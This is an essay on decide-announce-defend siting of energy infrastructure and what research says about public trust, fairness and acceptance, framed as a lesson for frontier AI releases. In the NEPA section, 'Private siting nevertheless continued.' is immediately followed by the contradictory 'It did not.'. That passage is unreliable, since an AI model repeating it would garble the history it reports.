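# Announce-and-defend releases of frontier AI and public trust: what the siting of energy infrastructure can teach

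## What decide-announce-defend means

Decide-announce-defend is planners' name for a common way of getting large projects built, in which a developer, such as an electric utility that wants a new power plant, settles the plan in private, announces it, and then defends it against objections. US utilities commonly chose their sites this way up to the 1970s, and many of their projects ended in long fights with neighbours, regulators and courts. Critics came to think that the order of the steps was partly to blame. If they were right, a developer that decides first and explains afterwards may lose its legitimacy, meaning the public's belief that it has the right to decide. Is this true, and does it also apply to the companies that build artificial intelligence?

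On the AI side, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When a company launches one, it usually publishes a system card, often a long technical document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some launches are staged releases, in which the company first opens the model to a small group, such as security specialists or selected customers, and later to others.

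### Where the term comes from

The phrase "decide-announce-defend" goes back at least to the 1978 doctoral dissertation of Dennis Ducsik, who studied citizen participation in power plant planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983) take it from him in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* and describe each step. First the developer makes a series of technical choices with engineers, market analysts and lawyers, typically without talking to local government or to anyone who will live near the result. Most developers can't force a landowner to sell, so they keep quiet until they hold an option on the land they want. Next the developer announces the site and the technology as a package, and any alternatives on offer tend to look like decoys. Then the developer starts applying for permits. The public gets a hearing only at this stage, when the developer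 already has a firm position to defend.

O'Hare and colleagues saw this sequence in projects as different as small halfway houses for juvenile delinquents and large nuclear power plants. The pattern is therefore one of timing and secrecy and doesn't depend on electricity, so it is reasonable to look for it in other industries.

The fullest official account came in November 1981 from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had asked whether regulators and the public should be involved earlier in site planning. GAO's staff spoke to officials in all 50 states, to energy companies and their consultants, and to citizens' groups. *The Federal Government Should Encourage Early Public, Regulatory, And Industry Cooperation* describes the industry's habit as "deciding privately on a site, then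 announcing the siting commitment and defending it", and links it to extended conflict. It was a commitment because, by the time of the announcement, a company had often ordered equipment, arranged its financing and paid for studies of one site, with no other site in reserve. The company could no longer easily change the plan it was proposing to the public.

GAO set against this an approach that it called open planning, and it defined both of the words that carry the idea:

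- "Open" means that planners identify, understand and address the concerns of regulators and the public, as well as those of industry, while they are still choosing the site.
- "Early" means that these consultations take place before the developer's time, money and detailed planning commit it to one site and one plan.

A process can easily meet one condition and fail the other. A public hearing at the end of planning may be open to everyone, but, as GAO observed, it leaves them reacting to decisions already made. A private conversation with a regulator two years before the application is early, but no one else knows about it.

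Most of the open planning GAO described was consultation, in which the developer asks people for their views but keeps the decision. Consent goes further, because it lets the people affected refuse. GAO found eight examples that companies or their engineers had started, and in most of them members of the public or officials acted as voluntary advisers. Some suggested criteria at the start of the search, and others commented on the last few candidate sites. A few states took part of the choice away from companies. Maryland ran its own programme to select and buy power plant sites, and California and Minnesota compared alternative sites in mandatory state proceedings. GAO recommended only voluntary open planning, as a supplement to the later regulatory review. It noted that the approach was still uncommon, though most of the participants it contacted were satisfied.

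### Why the practice outlived the environmental laws

Before the 1960s, hardly anyone would have thought private siting needed a name. Companies looked for a technically sound and economical site, and a request from outsiders to take part would have seemed like meddling. Then the public grew angry about pollution, and the states and the federal government passed a series of laws. Across 20 power plants, the average number of permits rose from 2.1 for those whose planning ended before 1970 to 29.1 for those whose planning ended between 1975 and 1980, according to figures from an association of rural electric cooperatives that GAO reproduced.

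The most important new law for siting was the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). It created the environmental impact statement, a public assessment of how a project will affect its surroundings. The statement gave citizens an official role in the review of a power plant, and it could compare the proposed site with others. Private siting nevertheless continued.

It did not. A large energy project usually needed an impact statement because it needed a federal permit, and federal agencies usually waited for the permit application before starting the review. Companies applied after they had picked a site, so the law opened the review to the public but still left the choice of site to the companies. Ducsik and Thomas Austin, in an assessment that GAO quotes, wrote that NEPA firmly established the legitimacy of citizen involvement "albeit at a late stage".

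In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, tried to close this gap with regulations that added a step for deciding early and openly which issues an impact statement should cover. The council's officials said this "scoping" should ideally begin before a developer committed to a single site. But the regulations bound only federal agencies. A private company could still apply late, and several agency officials doubted that they had the authority to begin before receiving an application. GAO describes a developer that started building a coke plant in September 1979 with only local and state approvals, although part of the project was likely to need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Local residents asked for an impact statement before construction went further, but the Corps answered that it could do little until it received an application.

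The developer was not always at fault. Another company spent 19 months finding a federal agency to take charge of the impact statement for its power plant.

Accounts differ on whether NEPA preserved the old practice or produced it. *State of Play* (2022), a commentary from Good Energy Collective, a research organisation that works on nuclear power, says the nuclear industry chose to "adopt" decide-announce-defend after the law passed. GAO, writing much closer to the events, reports that the energy industry had "largely retained" its traditional approach. GAO's version is more convincing, partly because the commentary itself describes companies and government picking reactor sites without public input from the 1950s onwards. Companies probably did have to defend their decisions more often after 1969, since a company that needs only two permits has few occasions to do so.

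Utilities also had their own reasons for leaving things as they were, and these explain the slow pace of change better than arrogance does. Ducsik sets them out in the introduction to *Public Involvement In Energy Facility Planning* (1987), a collection on the experience of electric utilities. Many companies hoped that the new licensing laws would settle whether a plant was acceptable, so that they would not need a new way of dealing with the public. These laws provided for participation like that in a courtroom, with formal parties and opposing cases. Anything less formal alarmed managers. In interviews that Ducsik held in the mid-1970s, many predicted that citizen involvement would prove a "can of worms", and one argued that letting "undefined forces" into the decision would make a vast investment much too risky. The same manager thought the benefits of participation were potentially high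 but "generally invisible", while its drawbacks were easy to imagine.

Utilities also faced pressure to plan more openly. In 1975 Mason Willrich, then a law professor, told utility executives in their own trade magazine that a take-it-or-leave-it attitude was creating needless ill will. The Carter administration proposed a law in 1978 that would have had the nuclear regulator "encourage or require" open advance planning for reactors. By the time of the book, Ducsik counted at least 34 North American utilities that had dealt with the public outside adversarial hearings while planning a power plant, though they were still the exceptions.

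### Trust, legitimacy, acceptability and fairness

A developer that has "lost the public" may have lost any of several things. Four of them need separate names, because a developer can lose one and keep the others.

Acceptability is how favourably people judge the project itself. *Public participation in decision making, perceived procedural fairness and public acceptability* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and measures acceptability by asking people how good, positive, necessary and acceptable they find a project.

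Procedural fairness is how far people judge the process behind a decision to be open, unbiased and attentive to their interests, whatever the outcome. The same University of Groningen psychologists measure it with statements that, for example, the process is free of bias and takes sufficient account of local interests. Because these statements measure perceptions, a process can satisfy every legal requirement and still score badly.

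Trust is the willingness to rely on an organisation's competence and good intentions. *Effects of competence- and integrity-based trust on public acceptability* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes competence-based trust, which rests on a company's knowledge and expertise, from integrity-based trust, which rests on its honesty, openness and concern for the public interest. Someone may have the first without the second if, for example, they are sure that a utility can run a reactor safely but also sure that it would hide a leak.

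Legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and people can hold it while disliking the decision-maker. People act on this belief when they go along with a ruling because they think they ought to, rather than from fear of a penalty or hope of a reward. The idea owes much to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*). Philosophers also use the word normatively, for power that is in fact justified, and some of them tie it to the justification of coercion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). The two senses can differ widely, since people may believe in an authority that has no good claim on them, and surveys and experiments can measure only the belief.

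Suppose a utility wants to run a high-voltage line past a village. One resident thinks the line is ugly and wishes it were somewhere else, so its acceptability to her is low. But she went to the meetings, saw the planners move two pylons after objections, and read their reasons for refusing a third change, and she thinks the decision was fair. She also thinks the state's utility commission had the right to approve the route, but she doubts that the company will keep its promise to replant the trees. Her neighbour will earn rent from a pylon on his field and is delighted with the project, but he is convinced that the company fixed the route before it called the first meeting.

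An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives good evidence that people can see a decision process as fairer without finding the project more acceptable. Some students read that a board made up half of company representatives and half of citizens would take all decisions about a wind park outside the city centre. Others read that the energy company would decide alone. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the fairness of the process at 4.27 on average and the second at 3.05. Their ratings of the wind park itself were 5.03 and 4.88, too close to count as a difference. Across the students, though, those who thought the process fairer also tended to like the project more. The experiment is rather weak evidence about how people behave when the turbines are real, because it was small and the plan was invented. The analysis covered 90 students, after the researchers excluded 129 others who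 misremembered who was to take part in the decision.

### Levels of public involvement

"Participation" can mean anything from a leaflet to a referendum, so claims about whether it works mean little unless we know which kind is meant. *Barriers and benefits of public participation in energy transitions* (Radtke, 2025), a review of 129 studies from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, distinguishes four levels of participation.

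| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The developer tells people about the project | A leaflet or website |
| Consultation | The developer asks for feedback | An information evening with questions and comments |
| Involvement | The developer brings people into the work of shaping the project | A citizens' assembly, workshop or round table |
| Empowerment | The population makes the political decision on the final project | A ballot vote |

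The important difference is between empowerment, in the last row, and the other three. In those three, the developer may listen closely and change a good deal, but people who still object cannot refuse. Empowerment lets them refuse, so it amounts to consent. According to a summary of the review by RIFS, the research institute in Potsdam where Radtke works, empowerment is also the rarest of the four, while information and consultation are the most common. Like many real arrangements, the joint board in the Groningen experiment does not fit neatly on the scale, because its citizens shared the decision without holding a majority.

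Decide-announce-defend can include the first two levels. The announcement is information and the permit hearing is a kind of consultation, so a company that follows the pattern can truthfully say that it informed and consulted the public. The scale doesn't show when the public is consulted or how much is still undecided. Liu and colleagues separate major aspects of a project, such as its location, from minor ones, such as the detailed design of the equipment, and note that public influence is often limited to the minor ones. Their other study, on trust, used such a scenario, in which the energy company had already chosen the site of a wind farm and the number of turbines, but residents could still have a say on the turbines' size and colour.

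## How a decision made in private leads to conflict

Developers leave only minor details open to consultation partly because the major ones are by then too expensive to change. This early commitment is also where the trouble with decide-announce-defend begins. GAO's 1981 report lists five reasons private siting has so often ended in long conflict: commitment to one plan, misunderstandings with regulators, late hearings, adversarial proceedings and appeals. In that order, they explain how a plan that looked settled can end up in court.

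### From commitment to the courts

By the time a company applies for its licences, it has already put time and money into one plan, and its managers have usually grown attached to it. Suppose a utility can build at either of two sites that differ only in their neighbours. Studies and design will cost $30 million at either site. People near site A will object, and fighting them will cost another $20 million, while nobody near site B will object. If the utility learns this before spending anything, it will choose B. But if it learns this after spending $30 million at A, moving to B would mean spending another $30 million on studies and design, so it saves $10 million by staying and fighting the neighbours.

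The utility in this example behaves sensibly, but real companies may also stick to a plan after it has stopped making sense, which researchers call escalating commitment. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examined this at the Long Island Lighting Company, which built the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. Shoreham cost billions of dollars, against an early estimate of $75 million, and never entered commercial operation. This is one extreme case, and almost all the earlier research on escalation concerned individuals. But a public announcement probably makes a plan harder to drop, since managers who have called a site the best available would have to explain why it no longer is.

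A company that works in private also has to guess what regulators want. It may learn only after applying that the agency disagrees with it about which topics the application must cover or how to carry out the supporting studies. The company then has to repeat work while its equipment is on order. The delay is also hard to plan for. GAO cites case studies of coal plants in which environmental impact statements took from one year to more than five.

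Then come the public hearings. According to GAO, valid issues come up at these "eleventh hour" hearings and take more time and money to address. In other words, the objectors are often right about something. A hearing may be the first time anyone outside the company and its consultants has looked hard at the plan, so mistakes come to light there.

A hearing is a poor place to fix them. It is so much like a courtroom that an offer to move a cooling tower can look like an admission that the whole application was careless, and both sides harden their positions. The losing side can then file administrative appeals and go to court, and each round costs both sides more.

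Some utilities recognised for themselves that deciding in private led to conflict. By 1970 Northern States Power, which was planning a plant in Minnesota, had spent seven or eight years fighting over its sites. It won those fights but lost a lot of goodwill and money. In an internal analysis quoted by GAO, the company blamed its habit of making environmental judgements alone and concluded that "the public is really attacking the method by which these judgements were reached".

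Privacy still has advantages for a developer. News of a planned site can set off speculation that raises land prices. Opponents may use what they learn in early talks to fight the project later, and competitors may learn something too. Regulators also have a reason to keep their distance, since early meetings with a company can look like collusion. A company that keeps quiet avoids these problems but accepts the risk of a conflict that may never happen.

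### Two generating units that ran years late

GAO describes a utility that decided in 1971 to add two generating units at a site where it already had a power plant. The utility chose the site with almost no input from regulators or the public, then met unpleasant surprises from both during the regulatory proceedings. It had planned to start running the units in 1975, but by the time of GAO's report it expected to start them in 1983 and 1985. Their cost had risen from $800 million to about $1.8 billion.

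The process was only partly to blame for the overrun. Congress made major changes to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, which further complicated the project. Talks with the neighbours in 1971 could hardly have revealed that these changes were coming. Inflation must also account for some of the increase, since US consumer prices more than doubled between 1971 and 1981, though the project would have avoided most of that inflation if it had opened on time.

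The company's representative told GAO that "surprises are what hurts and the later one gets surprised the more it hurts," and that the company now wanted to hear objections while it could still deal with them with an eraser. For its next plant, the company talked much more with regulators and the public before choosing a site, and an official reported that the project was on schedule with no real surprises. This is encouraging, but it compares two plants from different years and relies on the company's own assessment of both.

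GAO acknowledged that such stories prove little. Its staff had hoped to measure the time and money that open planning saved or wasted, but couldn't, because conditions differed too much from year to year and state to state, and no company they found had kept its siting costs separate from other planning costs. They had to rely mainly on the opinions of the people involved.

The report also names other causes of conflict. Some companies planned badly, and regulators changed the rules or administered them poorly. Some citizens opposed industrial development or nuclear technology on principle, and they would presumably have fought a reactor however early the utility involved them. GAO therefore claims only that many people believed late participation made these conflicts worse. The causal chain is convincing, particularly where it rests on the cost of changing course, but nobody had measured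 how much of the average delay it explains.

*Public Participation in Energy Facility Siting I* (1990), a detailed study of six power plants in the Ohio River Basin, four coal-fired and two nuclear, gives some support to both kinds of explanation. According to the study, utilities damaged public trust by buying a site and starting limited work there before the draft environmental impact statement came out. The public comments on that draft, so an earlier purchase could make the comments look pointless. The study also found that the public had no part in the early screening of sites and got little information during the long wait for the draft. But utilities also had grievances. Regulators changed their criteria along the way, permits came with time limits, and opponents could threaten legal action, all of which made the outcome harder to predict.

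### When disputes begin

If the announcement sets off the conflict, disputes should cluster early in a project's life. *Controversy in wind energy construction projects* (LaPatin, Spearing and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern. The researchers narrowed 8,326 academic articles to the 11 that described a controversial energy project in enough detail, then sorted passages from them by who acted, what they did and when. Of the 87 passages assigned to a project phase, 77 concerned the proposal phase, when the design is not yet final, and only two concerned the permitting phase that follows. A further 105 news articles about wind projects were also concentrated on the proposal phase.

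Legal or governmental action was the most common form of opposition in the passages, at 34 per cent. In Turkey, for example, the developers of the Saklıkent hydropower plant asked to withdraw their permits in 2013 after three years in court. Developers seem to have defended their plans until they succeeded or failed more often than they revised them. They carried on without changes in 20 per cent of the passages about their reactions, abandoned the project in another 20 per cent, and changed the design in 14 per cent.

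However, these are percentages of passages, and a single long dispute can supply many of them. Every project in the sample was controversial, so we can't tell from the study whether projects that developers planned openly had fewer disputes. LaPatin and colleagues also suggest that objections peak early because outsiders first hear of a project when someone proposes it. Objections would come early under open planning as well, but the developer could still do more about them. Near Queanbeyan in Australia, residents took their concerns about noise and wildlife to council meetings, and the developer agreed to consider those concerns when placing its turbines.

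Conflict with the public starts before developers lose money to it. For its *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report*, Berkeley Lab surveyed 123 people who work on permitting and community relations at 62 US companies in 2023. They ranked both community opposition and restrictive local ordinances among the top three causes of delay and cancellation, according to Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts*. Grid connection problems, however, were the most common cause of delay. Delays and cancellations happened most often during permitting, according to the energy training company EUCI, and a cancelled project cost its developer on average more than $2 million for solar and $7.5 million for wind. Fewer than one in five of the people the laboratory approached replied, and they were describing their own industry's setbacks.

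### "Not in my back yard"

Developers often blame the conflict on selfish neighbours instead. The usual label is NIMBY, for "not in my back yard", which *NIMBYism revisited* defines as a term for people who resist a project near their homes while accepting similar projects elsewhere.

The mistake is easy to make because the people who object usually do live nearby, and many of them say they have nothing against wind farms in general. A company that has spent years comparing sites in private is especially likely to make it. Its engineers are already convinced that the site is a good one, so any remaining objections look to the company like ignorance or self-interest.

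If NIMBY feeling drives opposition, people who live near a project should like it less than people who live farther away. *Proximity, NIMBYism, and Public Support for Energy Infrastructure* (Konisky, Ansolabehere and Carley, 2020) tested this with 16,200 Americans and a range of real projects then in development. It found little evidence that distance or NIMBY objections mattered much. Support depended more on how people rated their local environment, how they felt about risk, how much they worried about climate change and whether they trusted energy companies. According to slides on the study from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), people near a project and people farther away saw its costs and benefits in similar ways.

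Other researchers had long doubted the NIMBY explanation. Sovacool, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Conflicted transitions*, trace the criticism back to the early 1990s and cite work from sociology, geography, political science and psychology. The review *Thirty Years of North American Wind Energy Acceptance Research* calls the explanation "invalid". It warns that treating opposition as something to overcome hinders understanding of it, and that ignoring complaints about the sound and sight of turbines can make conflict worse.

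The evidence against the NIMBY explanation is not quite conclusive, though. *Energy infrastructure, NIMBYism, and public opinion* (Carley, Konisky and colleagues, 2020) reviewed three decades of surveys and found that studies of NIMBY attitudes often had designs too weak to support firm conclusions. *A systematic review of public acceptability and perceived impacts* (Görsch, Perlaviciute and Steg, 2025) covered 141 articles and found that people typically rated local projects lower than the same technology in general. This held for wind, natural gas, biomass and carbon capture, but people typically rated local nuclear projects higher than nuclear power in general.

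So place seems to matter, at least for some technologies. But a lower rating for a local project is poor evidence of selfishness. Someone can like wind power and still object to turbines on a particular ridge because eagles nest there, or because the company leased the ridge before telling anyone.

*End of the Line*, by Hess, McKane and Pietzryk, examines disputes over proposed power lines in the United States and Canada that were active between 2009 and 2019. The researchers used news reports, government and company documents, and opponents' websites to write case histories of 78 disputes, which had lasted 5.9 years on average. They analysed the 70 that had ended by the end of 2020 and sorted the opponents' arguments into 12 types.

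The most common arguments were about who would bear the harm, including damage to property, health and the local economy. These arguments were partly self-interested, but opponents also argued that a line would damage wildlife and landscapes, or that it would cross Indigenous land without due respect. Some questioned whether the region needed the line at all, sometimes citing expert studies of future demand. Others complained about the process, for example that the developer had been secretive or had failed to notify them. Hess and colleagues point out that developers often fix the possible routes before holding meetings to pick one and sell the project.

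Opponents had some success. Nineteen of the 70 lines were never built, and in other cases the developer changed the route, buried part of the line or paid more compensation than usual. Local or state officials were among the opponents in 16 of the 19 failures, but their support was not necessarily decisive, because they were active in 51 of the 70 cases, including many in which the line went ahead. Lawsuits stopped or changed some projects, but across all 70 they had no clear link with the outcome. Lines promoted as carriers of clean energy were somewhat more likely to fail or to change in ways that opponents wanted, perhaps because many of them crossed several states and so needed more approvals.

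Because Hess and colleagues studied only lines that met opposition, their study can't show that private planning caused the disputes. It does show that "selfish" is a bad summary of what opponents say. A developer who believes opponents are selfish will also tend to miss objections that it could have met cheaply, such as a request for a different route.

### Losing trust and winning it back

A siting fight can also affect a company's later projects, because people may remember it when the company returns. *Risk perception and trust* (Slovic, Kunreuther and MacGregor, 1996) treats trust between the parties as a prerequisite for siting waste facilities. If that is right, those later projects depend heavily on whether the company can rebuild trust as quickly as it loses it.

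The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that conflict over risky technologies came from distrust rather than public ignorance. He asked people how various news events at a large nuclear plant in their community would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle. It implies that one botched announcement can destroy the trust a company earned through years of safe operation.

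Later studies have mostly found the same pattern, but researchers disagree about why it appears. One possibility is that bad news is more informative than good news. Another is that people interpret news to fit what they already believe. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so they would have taken bad news about it seriously and dismissed the good.

To separate these explanations, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and compared those with different attitudes to it. People with clear views, for or against, interpreted events to fit those views, which supports the second explanation. But among people without clear views, bad news still had a larger effect than good news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also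 found that existing attitudes persist. People who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news.

Recent experiments have tested this asymmetry outside industry. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) randomly assigned 1,973 people in China to read about an honest street-food seller who changed his frying oil daily, a restaurant manager who broke the rules by reusing old oil, or nothing. The bad story lowered trust in people generally by 0.43 standard deviations, while the good story raised it by 0.23. This is strong evidence that the asymmetry exists outside the West and outside arguments about nuclear power, although the study measured trust in people generally rather than trust in a company.

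The asymmetry doesn't appear in every study. In *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), Chinese students played a game in which they could take a safe 10 yuan or rely on a partner, who might share fairly and leave them with 15 or act selfishly and leave them with 8. Students who had just had a selfish partner lost more trust than students with a fair partner gained, though the difference was only just statistically significant. In a second study, students relied on a description instead of their own experience, and good and bad information had about equal effects. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's result, because Liang's participants had only read a news story.

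Slovic's principle therefore describes undecided people reasonably well. For everyone else, their existing opinion of the company matters at least as much as the latest news about it. A developer new to an area probably has the most to lose from a secretive start, because many of its neighbours will not yet have an opinion. If a company has a history of siting fights, the people who distrust it will tend to discount even a sincere offer to consult them.

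## What a fair process does to trust and acceptance

If some neighbours discount even a sincere offer to consult them, a developer may wonder whether a fair process is worth the trouble. Some researchers have surveyed people who live near finished projects about the process and the result. Others have run experiments in which they describe an invented project to different people, vary how the decision is made, and compare the reactions. The experiments can separate cause from effect more easily than the surveys, but they measure reactions to hypothetical turbines.

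### What the neighbours of American wind farms say

*Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) reports the survey with the widest reach. In 2016 the researchers questioned 1,705 people who lived within 8 km of a large wind turbine, drawn at random from the homes around more than 600 US projects. This improved on much of the earlier research, which consisted of case studies, often of projects that were already controversial. For the questions about process, the researchers used only the answers of people who had moved in before construction and had heard of the project by then, since others had little chance to take part.

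These roughly 900 people had not been deeply involved. Only 13 per cent agreed that they personally had a say in the planning, and 23 per cent agreed that the community had been able to influence the outcome, such as the number of turbines. Yet 48 per cent agreed that the developer had been open and transparent, and 41 per cent thought the process moderately or very fair. So at least a quarter of them thought the process fair without agreeing that they had a say in it.

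Firestone and colleagues used regression to see which beliefs mattered most, estimating how much their fairness rating rose with each belief when the other beliefs and circumstances stayed the same. The rating ran from 0 to 8 and combined two answers, one on how fair the process was and one on how annoying the planning and construction had been. It rose by 0.96 points for each step up a five-step scale of agreement that the developer was open and transparent. It rose by 0.35 points per step for the belief that the community could influence the outcome, and by about 0.2 each for the beliefs that the community had a say and that the respondent did. So someone who agreed that the developer was open would rate the process nearly two points fairer than someone who disagreed, while moving from "disagree" to "agree" on all three other beliefs would add only 1.5 points.

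This is surprising if a fair process is mainly one that gives people power. One possible reason is that most residents never tried to use any power. Only 17 per cent had been to a meeting, and the rest could judge the developer only by what it told them and what they heard from others. But we don't know what residents meant by "open and transparent", which the researchers left for later work. Some may have meant that the company published its plans early, and others that its local representative was friendly and answered the phone.

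People also liked the wind farm itself more if they thought the process was fair, the developer was open and the community could influence the outcome. Having a say made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for these other beliefs.

People with a turbine on their land tended to rate the planning process as fairer, and they may well have been treated more fairly. Berkeley Lab (2022) found that, in the planning of two wind farms, Bent Tree and Blue Creek, landowners who stood to receive payments met the developer early and in private. Their neighbours had few chances to take part, since the rules often require no more than one public meeting. "Once the leases are signed, it's a done deal," one local official told the researchers. Neighbours who disagree about whether a process was fair can therefore both be accurately describing how it treated them.

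### Why the correlations may run backwards

People's opinions of a wind farm can shape how they remember its developer. Suppose two neighbours go to the same meeting and hear the same answers from the developer's representative. Six years later, one has grown fond of the turbines and remembers the representative as frank, while the other can't sleep for the noise and remembers him as slippery. In a survey, the neighbour who remembered the developer as open would report liking the wind farm more, even though the developer treated them both alike.

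Liu and colleagues, the Groningen psychologists, raise a problem with earlier siting research. People may say the public had influence because they already found the project acceptable or the process fair.

The American data give some reason to worry that people's opinions of wind power coloured their judgement of the process. Residents who favoured wind power in general rated the process as fairer, by 0.60 points for each step on a four-step scale, a larger figure than the one for the community's influence over the outcome. Their general opinion of wind power should otherwise have little to do with how one company ran its meetings. The turbines dated from 2010 on average, so many people were recalling events from six or more years before. Firestone and colleagues also asked what people had thought of the project before construction, but in the same survey, so those answers relied on memory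 too.

The date of a survey also matters because opinions can change as a project proceeds. *Public acceptance of wind energy* (Ruddat, 2022) describes Dutch research in which people viewed a local wind farm favourably before planning began, less favourably during siting, and favourably again once the turbines were running. Residents who have come to accept the turbines may also have forgiven the company.

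The American sample leaves out some of the people with the most to say about unfair processes. It covers only wind farms that companies built, so it excludes any community that was angry enough to stop one. Residents who hated their wind farm may have moved away. Only 14 per cent of eligible telephone numbers and 18 per cent of eligible addresses produced a response, and people who answered online or by post after not answering the telephone were among the least likely to call the process fair. Those who never answered may have been even more critical.

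A more recent survey relies on much smaller numbers. In *Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects*, Miguel, Robaina and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 residents of six municipalities in central Portugal and concluded that participation was associated with better opinions of fairness. But only 32 people answered the questions that compare participants with others. The layout of the published table is also ambiguous. On one reading, 83 per cent of the people who took part in a consultation felt that the project had considered their concerns, against 65 per cent of those who did not take part. On the other, the figures are 43 and 22 per cent. Either way, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in ten, and the researchers found no significant effect of participation in their statistical models.

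In the Portuguese study, among residents who answered the questions on wind, 39 per cent of those who knew that the project had gone through an environmental impact assessment saw negative impacts from it, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not know. Legal review by itself apparently did little to reassure people, which fits the American experience with impact statements after 1969.

Bigger surveys of the same kind would not show whether a fair process makes people like a project or whether people who already like a project see its process as fairer. Researchers could question the same people before, during and after a project, or assign people to different processes at random. With random assignment, people's liking for a project can't affect the process they get.

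### The wind park experiment

Liu and colleagues took the second approach in three experiments with Dutch students. In the first, on a wind park, a joint board of citizens and company representatives made the process look fairer but hardly made the project more acceptable. Acceptability rose by about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, though the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.70.

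This is puzzling, because the students who thought the process fairer also tended to like the project more.

The researchers split the effect of participation into two parts with a mediation analysis. One part passes through perceived fairness, and the other, the direct path, is whatever remains. The arithmetic goes like this:

1. The joint board raised perceived fairness by 1.22 points.
2. Among students who had read about the same process, each extra point of perceived fairness went with 0.65 points more acceptability. The part that passes through fairness is therefore 1.22 × 0.65, or about 0.79.
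3. Among students who thought the process equally fair, those who had read about the joint board rated the project 0.65 points lower than those who had read about the company. (That this number also appears in the previous step is a coincidence.) The direct path is therefore −0.65.
4. Together the two parts make 0.79 − 0.65, or about 0.14, which is the small overall gain in acceptability.

Participation seems to have helped and harmed the project almost equally. Students liked the fairness of the joint board, but something else about it put them off.

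Liu and colleagues suggest that the students doubted whether ordinary citizens know enough to plan something as complex as a wind park. This is plausible, since the board was to decide everything, including the facilities' size and location, but the researchers did not test it. In their two later experiments, they tested another possible explanation, the time that participation takes, by varying how much time students would have to give up. This had no effect on acceptability.

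The negative direct path may also be partly a product of the method. The experiment randomized which students read about the joint board, but not how fair they thought the process was. If students who like wind parks rate any process as fairer, then some of the 0.65 in step 2 reflects the effect of acceptability on perceived fairness, as in the surveys, and the real effect of fairness on acceptability is smaller. This would not change the overall gain of 0.14, which comes from the random assignment. Because that gain is the sum of the two paths, if the estimate for the fairness path is too high, the estimate for the direct path is too low by the same amount. If a point of fairness really adds only 0.30 points of acceptability, the fairness path is worth 0.37 and the direct path shrinks from −0.65 to −0.23. If it adds about 0.11, the direct path is about zero.

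The 0.14 is therefore the number to rely on, and the story of two opposing effects is a reasonable guess.

Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 129 of the 222 students for misremembering who was to take part. Exclusions after random assignment can leave two groups that differ in other ways, though the pattern of results was the same with these students included. More than half of the students got the central fact about the process wrong moments after reading it. Residents who glance at a developer's leaflet are unlikely to do much better, and a fair process can hardly improve their opinions if they don't know about it.

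### Major and minor decisions

In their other two experiments, Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people can influence the major aspects of a project or only the minor ones. A developer already committed to a site can offer influence over only the minor ones.

This time the project concerned the students' own lives. They read that their faculty wanted to stop using fossil fuels and was considering moving all lectures to energy-efficient buildings outside the city centre. To make the best use of solar and wind power, lectures would run from about 7 in the morning to 10 at night, instead of the current 9 to 5, and some would take place at weekends.

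Some students then read that students would have a say on every aspect of the plan, including whether to move at all, and that they could propose alternatives. The others read that the faculty had already decided on the move, as in decide-announce-defend, but that students could help settle the details: whether the first lecture would begin at 7 or 8, whether the last would end at 9 or 10, and whether weekend classes would be on Saturdays or Sundays.

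The researchers ran this experiment with 142 students and repeated it with 129 others, after excluding those who misremembered how much they could influence. In the repeat, they also asked the students to sign up for a meeting about the plan, to make participation seem less hypothetical. Only 25 of the 129 wanted to go. The table shows all three experiments. Wind park ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, and lecture ratings were on a scale from −3 to 3.

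| Experiment | Comparison | Perceived fairness | Acceptability | Path through fairness | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind park | Company alone → joint board | 3.05 → 4.27 | 4.88 → 5.03 (not significant) | +0.79 | −0.65 |
| Lectures | Minor → major influence | 0.23 → 1.55 | 0.42 → 1.09 | +0.63 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Lectures, with sign-up | Minor → major influence | 0.51 → 1.38 | 0.98 → 0.77 (not significant) | +0.58 | −0.79 |

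More influence made the process seem fairer every time, by between 0.9 and 1.3 points, but it made the project more acceptable only once. When students just read about the lecture plan, influence over major aspects raised acceptability by 0.67 points, almost entirely because the process seemed fairer. When the researchers also invited them to a meeting, the gain disappeared. The invitation is the obvious difference between the two versions, but it isn't clear why it would have this effect. Perhaps it made the students think harder about who would turn up and what they would decide.

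Even the gain of 0.67 may not be due to fairness alone. Students with a say on everything were rating a plan that they might still be able to change or stop. A student who expected to vote down the 7 o'clock lectures could reasonably find the plan more acceptable, however fair or unfair she thought the process. This makes the effect of fairness hard to isolate, but a developer need not mind, because early consultation is partly meant to produce a plan that people like better.

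None of the three experiments tests whether a say on minor matters is better than no say at all, though that is the choice a committed developer faces.

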